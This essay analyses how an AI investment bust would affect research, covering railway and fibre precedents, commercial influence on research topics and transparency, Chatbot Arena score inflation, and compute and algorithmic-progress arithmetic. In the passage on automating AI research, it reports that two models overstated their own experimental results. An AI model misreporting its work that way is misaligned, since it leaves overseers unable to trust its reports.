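The Business Times compares the present boom in AI investment with Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the rush to lay optical fibre in the late 1990s. In both cases the technology worked and demand eventually arrived, but too late for many of the investors who had paid for the construction.

British railway companies often let investors buy shares for a small deposit and demanded the rest in instalments as they built the lines. Share prices began to fall in 1845, but construction kept rising until 1847, partly because shareholders still owed those instalments. The final collapse ruined thousands of investors. Anthropic's commitments could similarly sustain construction after share prices fall, because Google, Amazon and Broadcom can expect payment for years afterwards.

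American telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on their networks in the late 1990s. By 2001 they were using only a few percent of the fibre they had laid. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and by 2002 the Nasdaq had lost almost 80% of its value. Investors who later bought some of the bankrupt networks for a small fraction of their original cost made large profits, and internet users got cheap capacity.

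Anyone who bought AI chips after a bust would have less time to profit from them than buyers of railway track or optical fibre had. Track and fibre stayed useful for decades, but The Business Times estimates that an AI chip may be economically useful for only two to five years. Data centre buildings and their power connections last much longer. So do published research and open-weight models, which people could keep using and improving even if the companies that developed them went bankrupt.

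### What a bust would do to AI research

A bust would probably make computing power cheaper, which would partly protect research from the fall in funding. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, of which 40 cents pays for electricity and upkeep. An owner with no other customers does better to rent it out for anything above 40 cents than to leave it idle. If the price falls to 50 cents, a laboratory whose budget has halved can rent twice as many chips as before.

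This would last only a few years, because companies would build few new data centres at those prices. The cheap chips would also suit some researchers better than others. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

Long contracts for computing power would have mixed effects on research in a bust. If customers left Anthropic, it would still owe Google and Amazon for computing power, so its researchers could use the idle chips at little extra cost. But the company would have to cut spending elsewhere, most likely by employing fewer people. If it couldn't pay at all, its suppliers might prefer to renegotiate, since they would otherwise be left with the equipment in a market full of idle chips.

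Researchers are more exposed to a bust than they were in the 1980s. Established professors mostly stayed in the field after the expert-system bust because universities kept paying them. Many leading researchers now work for companies that can lay them off, and their pay often includes shares. Researchers who were laid off would keep their skills, and surviving companies could hire them for lower pay, but some would leave AI. Universities could offer them only a few jobs, at much lower pay.

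Start-ups with unusual ideas would probably suffer most in a bust. *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, a 2013 paper by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, found that American venture-backed companies were less likely to reach the stock market if they got their first investment in a hot market. But those that did were worth more when they listed, and they had more patents, which were cited more often. This suggests that investors in hot markets back riskier and more original companies, rather than simply lowering their standards.

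If the same is true of AI, a bust would damage alternatives to today's language models more than language models themselves. A start-up with a new kind of learning algorithm and no product has to persuade investors that it will succeed with an approach that much richer companies haven't explored, whereas Anthropic can show them $17 billion of quarterly revenue. A bust might therefore reduce the variety of research much more than the number of researchers.

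Research inside profitable companies is the safest from a bust. According to Bernstein's newsletter, Google can largely pay for DeepMind, its chips and its data centres from advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business. Amazon and Alphabet each generated about $42 billion in cash before capital expenditure in the third quarter, so either could halve its construction and have plenty left. But even Alphabet can't change its plans freely, because it has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. A cut would probably also slow its research, since DeepMind's researchers need many of the same chips as its cloud customers.

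A bust would move research towards a few large companies, whose managers would be under pressure to spend less. DeepMind's loss of £470 million in 2018 was too small to worry most of Alphabet's shareholders. They are much more likely to object to capital expenditure of about $200 billion a year, most of it for AI.

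## How commerce changed what researchers study, measure and publish, 1986 to 2026

Selling an unfinished system can fund research and also inform it, because customers try things that its researchers didn't think to test. But a company that depends on those customers has reasons to study whatever sells, keep its methods from competitors and publish flattering test scores. All three can make research less informative, at least for people outside the company.

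### What researchers learn from customers

Some AI failures appear only in use. Epic, which sells medical records software to hospitals, developed a program to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the program looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Selling the program did not by itself reveal the problem; somebody had to compare its warnings with what happened to patients, and by then hospitals were already using it.

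Use also produces data and shows what people want. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A developer that tested its models only in English would by then have missed almost half of this demand. But the site's visitors are not typical of everyone who might use AI. One set of 33,000 conversations from the site included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

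Commercial use changed research on expert systems. Senator reviewed the papers at AAAI, the main American AI conference, and found that "knowledge acquisition", the work of getting rules from specialists, first appeared as a category in 1986, with four papers. A year later the organisers grouped it with machine learning, perhaps because they recognised that collecting knowledge by hand was not enough. By 1990 the dominant subject was case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past cases and adapts their solutions.

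Researchers had studied machine learning long before this, but companies gave them a practical reason to work on it by showing how much work hand-written rules took to maintain. DEC had to change half of XCON's rules every year, whereas a laboratory with a demonstration of a few hundred rules would hardly have noticed the upkeep. This lesson did little for the companies that had learned it, because it was a reason to move away from the hand-written rules they were selling.

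### Whether research became narrower

AAAI's proceedings also show how quickly researchers can move to a commercially successful subject. Senator found one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He gives no totals for the conference, but it would have had to more than triple in size from 2024 to 2025 for its growth alone to explain that year's increase.

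Title counts are a crude measure. In 1983, AAAI put 19 papers on applications in its expert-systems category, and only six had "expert" in the title. The term "LLM" was new to most researchers in 2022, so some of the increase must come from a new name for work already under way. A paper that uses a language model to read medical records also counts the same as one about language models.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured variety more carefully. They started with 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and picked out those on AI. A program then grouped words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into topics. After removing topics that were too general or hard to interpret, they had 557.

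One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics and on how different the topics are. It adds up

*p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ

over all pairs of topics, where *p* is a topic's share of the papers and *d* is the distance between two topics, which is small if they often appear in the same paper. If papers divide evenly between two topics at a distance of 1, the index is 0.5, counting the pair in both directions. If 90% of the papers are on one topic, it falls to 0.18.

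By this measure, AI research became much more varied after 2012 and then stopped diversifying around 2017. A simpler measure of how evenly papers were spread gave nearly the same result. Variety presumably grew in the early years of the deep-learning boom because researchers were trying the new methods on many different problems. The data end in August 2020, so they don't show whether language models have since narrowed the field.

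Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that involved companies with the rest, using repeated random samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendations, computer chips and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Academics published more on medical scans, healthcare, law and ethics. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites the same research as finding that company papers receive about twice as many citations, so companies' choice of topics probably influences other researchers.

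The evidence that companies do narrower research is weaker when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for the number of papers each had published. Companies' research was clearly narrower in only five of the 18 versions of this analysis. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities may have followed the companies that hire their students, or both groups may have concentrated on the methods that worked best.

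AI research became more varied after the expert-system boom ended. Two general conferences had dominated the field, but by the early 2010s there were about a dozen, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. Rodney Brooks built simple robots that reacted to their surroundings like insects, and a company he co-founded later sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine the best of many candidate solutions, or tried to simulate living things in software.

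A bust is not good for research. The simulation of life faded as a general science, and researchers in every area had a harder time getting grants. But variety is useful as insurance, because nobody knew in 1990 that neural networks would turn out to matter most. Klinger and colleagues point out that a company that keeps a neglected method alive would receive only a small part of the benefit if the method eventually succeeded. Commercial payoff therefore draws researchers to a method that works but does little to preserve the alternatives.

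### Researchers move to companies

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (MIT IDE, 2023), published in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, measured companies' growing role in the field. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Their share of papers at leading conferences, even counting every paper with at least one company author, rose much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

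Companies have more recently hired academics who study the effects of AI. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists three economists and two philosophers who left universities for Google DeepMind or Anthropic's research institute. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in these fields. Access to unreleased models may attract them even more than the pay. They could learn things at a company that they would never have learned outside, but the public then has fewer independent experts to check the company's claims.

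### What companies keep secret

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, such as where their training data came from. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The criteria changed in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions, and the index added several secretive companies that year. But new entrants don't explain the whole fall, because all six developers whose changes the index lists also scored lower than the year before. Meta fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed its model's training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

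Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their models and with what effects. This weakens the case that selling unfinished AI keeps research informative. OpenAI may learn a lot from wide use about what its models get wrong, but researchers elsewhere learn little. If several companies run similar experiments and none publishes its failures, each will also pay to discover the same dead ends.

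Published model weights only partly solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Outsiders can run and modify such a model, but they can't repeat the work that produced it or tell which parts of the data account for its performance.

Research that a company prevented from appearing is harder to document because outsiders rarely hear of it. In the best-known case, Google objected to the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. Klinger and colleagues say the dispute eventually led to the dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, leading ethics researchers at the company. The paper came out in 2021 anyway. We can't infer from one dispute how often companies hold back technical results, but this one probably made other employees more careful about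 criticising their employer's products.

Modern Descartes' account of Google Brain suggests that openness could decline without anyone forbidding researchers to publish. Google had for some time linked researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company, which rewarded them for publishing. The author predicted that Google would instead reward business value and push its researchers towards language models, a change that would reduce publication.

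Commerce doesn't always favour secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about how they built their models. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history. Business customers may insist on knowing where the training data came from, because they could face legal trouble if the developer had no right to use it. But IBM competes less directly than OpenAI or Google to build the most capable model, so it also has less to lose by explaining its methods.

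Companies also give away a lot of useful software. Google and Meta released the programs that many academics use to train neural networks, and Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving companies were more likely to discuss shared code. Academic research would be slower and more expensive without these tools, even if their developers keep their most valuable results private.

### When a test score helps to sell a model

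Chatbot Arena converts its visitors' votes into a ranking of models. It assumes that each model has a strength *π*, and that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is

*π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

It then finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to scores of around 1,000 or more. This allows it to rank two models that were never compared directly, provided both were compared with some of the same other models. Journalists and AI companies paid close attention to the ranking, so a high position became valuable advertising.

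Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. The 17-point gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points, and it implies that the higher-scoring copy would win only about 52% of votes against the other. But four other models ranked between the two copies. A developer could therefore overtake several competitors by submitting one model twice and withdrawing the lower score.

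More submissions increase the advantage. If the margin of 20 points is a 95% margin, random errors typically move a score by about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would appear about 20 points better than it really was. In practice the versions differ, so part of the top scorer's higher score is real, and choosing it helps the developer find a better model. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differ, but the size of the benefit is unclear because one passage in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

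Developers could also learn what the voters were likely to ask. The Arena sent visitors' questions to the companies whose models answered them, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, changing only how much of it came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena, and used another AI model to judge the answers. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

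| Share of training data from the Arena | ArenaHard: wins against a Meta model | MMLU: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the model's success on the Arena's own questions but did not improve its general knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that such gains may not be real progress. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. But the questions came from real users, and a model that answers them better is more useful to those users. Because the improvement was narrow, the ranking would mislead a buyer who took it as a measure of general ability.

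Most of the authors worked for Cohere, which had models on the Arena. Cohere began the investigation after noticing that one of its models appeared in few contests. The authors had a commercial interest in showing that the ranking favoured larger competitors. However, anyone can verify that choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. DARPA's speech tests had avoided this problem because a neutral judge scored everyone on fresh recordings.

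Secrecy makes inflated scores harder to detect. Wan and colleagues found that no developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's correct answers were already in its training data.

### Revenue as a measure of progress

Revenue is harder to game than a leaderboard. Customers try a model on their own work and can stop paying if it doesn't help. A company can test 27 versions of a model and publish only the best leaderboard score, but it can't select its sales figures that way. But revenue also depends on several things besides what a system can do.

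Lower prices can reduce total AI revenue even when AI does just as much work. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by three points on a widely used index of ability, at 60% of the price. A customer who switched and kept the same usage would pay 40% less for nearly the same quality. Similarly, when cheaper workstations took sales from Lisp machines in the 1980s, the fall in revenue was weak evidence about expert systems.

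Sales also depend on how easily a company can reach customers. Epic already supplied hospitals with their medical records, which must have made it easier to sell them a flawed sepsis program. Google's researchers, by contrast, published the transformer in 2017, but Modern Descartes recalls a feeling inside Brain that the company was not turning important research into products. Anyone comparing chatbot revenue in 2022 would have badly underestimated what Google's researchers could do.

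Managers may also buy AI because their competitors have it. Even satisfied customers can be wrong about whether a product works, as were the programmers in METR's first experiment.

Revenue is most informative over short periods within one company, when prices and sales channels have hardly changed. If customers spend much more in the month after a new model comes out, they probably find it more useful. But sales are a poor measure for comparing two companies' abilities, and a doubling of revenue is even weaker evidence that AI is twice as close to matching human researchers.

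### Tasks that are easy to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Agents have improved rapidly at the first kind, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. But when frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers. Kapoor also co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the transparency index, so the three works are not fully independent criticisms of the industry.

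Commercial reward could contribute to this gap. In the earlier invented example, the bug fix was profitable even at low accuracy because it was quick to check, while the legal memo paid off only above a threshold. A company that slightly improves a coding agent can expect more sales within months. The same improvement in legal research might earn nothing until several more followed, and a company short of money would probably choose the coding agent.

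But easily checked tasks are also better for training, whether or not anyone will pay for the results. A program can run thousands of attempts at a problem, score them automatically and learn from the successful ones. Mathematics helps to separate the effect of easy checking from that of customer demand. Wan and colleagues note that models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and very few customers need such problems solved. Companies may have wanted the publicity, but if revenue from customers were the main influence, it is hard to see why models would have improved so much at competition mathematics.

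Customers also pay for a lot of open-ended work, such as drafting letters and giving advice, where no test can determine whether an answer is right. Developers can still ask users which answer they prefer, as Chatbot Arena does, and train models to win more votes. This gives them a commercial reason to improve models at open-ended tasks, but the training improves how good an answer looks to someone who may have spent only a few seconds judging it. A quick vote is a poor substitute for an expert's review when the question is a difficult research problem.

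Commercial reward therefore probably widens the gap without being its main cause. AI companies would be the most eager buyers of an agent that could do open-ended AI research. They already spend billions of dollars a year on that work, so a lack of demand for better papers can't explain why the agents' papers failed.

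## How much the pace of research depends on growing budgets, 2010 to 2026

AI has improved fastest in the years when companies spent the most on it. But computers also got cheaper in those years, and researchers found methods that get more out of the same computer. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, they would immediately lose only the progress that comes from increased spending. How much research would slow depends on how large that share is, and on whether cheaper computers and better methods also depend on growing budgets.

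### Spending, cheaper hardware and better methods

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest input to compare across decades. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated it for 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, or grew about 50% a year. Researchers could get most of that growth by replacing old computers with new ones at the same price. After 2010, it doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year, which is too fast to sustain on a fixed budget.

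Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year. If it grew 4.5-fold, and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, then spending on the largest training runs grew about 3.2-fold a year (4.5 / 1.4).

The third source is algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute. It is hard to measure over long periods because models soon get nearly every question on a test right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into one scale to compare models that never took the same test. It then separates the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

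The sixfold figure is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. An often-cited figure of about threefold a year covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The sixfold figure also depends on which models are compared. If one company trains a model inefficiently and another matches it much more efficiently a year later, the calculation shows rapid progress even if the best methods have hardly changed.

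### What flat budgets would do

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the algorithmic gain grows sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold a year. On a flat budget, training compute would grow only as fast as hardware improves, which is 1.4-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 8.4-fold.

Logarithms give a better idea of the slowdown than these multiples, because a model's abilities tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. Growth in training compute would fall to

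log 1.4 / log 4.5 = 22%

of its former rate. Growth in effective compute would fall to

(log 1.4 + log 6) / (log 4.5 + log 6) = 65%

Progress that used to take a year would take about 19 months. If algorithmic gains are only threefold a year, the pace would be 55% of what it was, and the same progress would take about 22 months.

The slowdown would be gradual at a company that owns its chips. Suppose chips last five years, and each year the company has bought 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Most of its chips are then new, so another year of purchases on the same budget increases its total computing power 2.1-fold. Growth is 1.7-fold in the second year of flat spending and falls to 1.4-fold only in the fifth. Growth would slow at once at a company that rents its chips on short contracts.

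A one-time cut would slow research less than a permanent end to growth. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so American developers could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than people might expect. If training compute is growing 27-fold a year, losing half of it would set developers back about two and a half months.

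### Whether better methods would keep coming

The 65% figure assumes that researchers would find better methods just as quickly on a flat budget. Some recent evidence supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

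A training run of that size is cheap by the industry's standards. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. But the statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how much a new method can add to the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration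 in three, which it attributes to reasoning models.

Developers make these models by adding a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published pretraining losses, which are lower when a model predicts text better, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. The figures are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
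|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

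Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that this is an artefact of the measurement, which used little text, but doubts it. If the acceleration is real, larger training runs and better methods could both have contributed.

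Better methods can be expensive to find. Reinforcement learning uses computing power too, and developers spend most of their research computing on experiments rather than on the final training run. A model that cost $140 million to train may depend on several billion dollars of earlier experiments, many of which failed. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

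Some methods also work much better in large training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, whose advantage over an older type of network grows with scale. A laboratory limited to small experiments could underestimate or reject such a method. But Google's researchers trained their first transformers in a few days on one machine with eight chips, and these models already translated better than competing designs. Small experiments were therefore enough to find the transformer, although only much larger ones showed how valuable it was.

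Scale can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old methods needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure is the relevant one if budgets stay flat.

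Davidson thinks the distortion is small in companies' own estimates, because the companies probably measure progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. It could be larger in public estimates that compare models released years apart.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as a combination of labour and experiments. Researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power is useless without ideas to test. He uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which

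pace of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company cut its research compute by three-quarters and kept all its staff, the pace would fall by almost half. If it held compute and staff constant, the formula alone implies that the pace would stay the same. That is too optimistic if researchers find the easiest improvements first, because each new gain then takes more experiments. Developers have multiplied their research budgets several times since 2024, and for much of that period progress was fast but fairly steady, as we would expect if improvements were getting harder to find.

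In November 2026, Anthropic provided a small test of how far cheap research can replace expensive training. It postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, but continued research on a smaller scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei expected this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

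Chinese developers stay close to American ones with far fewer chips partly because they can copy methods that American companies have already tested, and train their models on American models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies stopped increasing their budgets, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

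The table shows how the flat-budget calculation changes if algorithmic progress slows too. Effective compute grew 27-fold a year before the freeze.

| Algorithmic progress on a flat budget | Yearly algorithmic gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of former rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 6-fold | 8.4-fold | 65% |
| Slows by half | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold | 37% |
| Slows as much as compute growth | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 22% |

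The first row is probably close to correct for a year or two, since researchers would still have untested ideas and a growing stock of chips. After that, we think the second row is more likely. No leading laboratory has had a flat budget for long enough to test this.

### Market size and new drugs

It is hard to tell from AI sales alone how strongly money affects the pace of research. Better models bring in more revenue, and revenue pays for better models, so the two would rise together even if one of these effects were weak. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in a study of the drug industry, *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the baby boom generation aged, the American market grew for some kinds of drug and shrank for others. Drug companies could foresee these changes but not influence them.

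Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to roughly 4–6% more new drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues later used data from many countries, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), and found an increase of only about 0.23%. On their estimate, doubling a market would produce about 17% more new drugs. Both studies found that larger markets lead to more research, but their estimates of the effect differ by a factor of about 20.

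Even the larger estimate might not apply to a general freeze in AI budgets. When the market for heart drugs grows faster than the market for acne drugs, a company can move chemists from acne drugs to heart drugs, so part of the effect may come from shifting research rather than increasing it. Both studies also count drugs without measuring how good they are. They are better evidence that customers influence which problems researchers work on than that a larger total budget speeds up research.

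### AI as a research tool

AI might make up for flat budgets by doing more of the research itself. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents finished about 46% of a set of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Each task would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code to serve models to users.

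These were tasks that researchers had chosen to give to agents, so the figure doesn't mean that AI did 46% of OpenAI's research. The tools are also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or nearly $600,000 over 240 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a company with a flat budget would still have to decide how to divide its chips between running agents and running the agents' experiments.

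Inventing a new training method is a harder test for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to improve on a standard method and compared their results with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. The test covered one problem on a small budget, and the models might do better with more experiments.

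The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution to research. Suppose a researcher used to write 100 lines of code to test an idea, and an agent now writes 1,000 lines for the same test. AI's share has risen from 0% to 100%, but the researcher has still tested only one idea, and the experiment takes as long to run as before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a more demanding measure, the share of research and development that AI leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work since August and took part in more than 90%.

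Researchers' own impressions aren't much better. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey on how much AI helped for its small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's earlier experiment with programmers also showed that people can badly misjudge whether a tool makes them faster.

METR then spent several months examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded, in a summary Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3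 times in 2026.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

Tadepalli says METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which he considers too high. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas. After counting this extra research compute, he puts AI's share below half. In Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the pace with no extra compute, but only by 2 if research compute also doubled. Anthropic's spending on research computing rose about fivefold in a year, so growing budgets very likely contributed to the acceleration,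 even though METR is right that training runs did not grow unusually fast.

AI could still considerably reduce the slowdown from a budget freeze. If AI doubled research labour and compute stayed the same, algorithmic progress would be 1.46 times as fast under the formula. In the most favourable row of the flat-budget table, effective compute would then grow at about 90% of its former rate instead of 65%.

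The effect could be much larger if AI learned to do all of the research, because better methods would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Davidson describes this possibility with a ratio, *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

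### How forecasters expected budgets to grow

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on an assumption about how much people will be willing to spend. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, or almost elevenfold growth a year. With hardware improving 1.4-fold, the cost of the largest run would have risen nearly eightfold a year.

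In July of that year, Ryan Carey replied in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* that the trend would soon become unaffordable. He thought it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless AI drastically reshaped the economy, depending on how much governments or companies would pay and how fast hardware improved.

Growth slowed much sooner than that, and not because companies couldn't afford more. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, whereas the old trend implied more than 400 times as much. GPT-3 probably cost several million dollars to train, and several companies could have spent 100 times that if they had seen a good reason to. Carey was right that the trend would end, but his method could only show the latest date by which it had to.

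Ajeya Cotra was more cautious in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. This implies about $1.4 billion for 2026, which is ten times the rough cost of a run with 10²⁶ operations, although the largest runs may have cost much more than such a run.

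Cotra's rule was far too low as a forecast of total research computing. Anthropic alone spent at least $5.9 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. Companies put most of their money into experiments rather than the few enormous training runs she expected. A forecast of the largest run's cost can therefore be roughly right, or even too high, and still greatly underestimate research spending.

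In the model in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), investment grows fairly slowly until AI can do a few percent of the economy's cognitive work. People then "wake up" to its value, and investment in chips, software and training rises much faster. The model fits the surge in spending after ChatGPT fairly well, but it is hard to test precisely because there is no agreed way to measure what share of cognitive work AI can do, and because investors also responded to what they hoped AI would do later.

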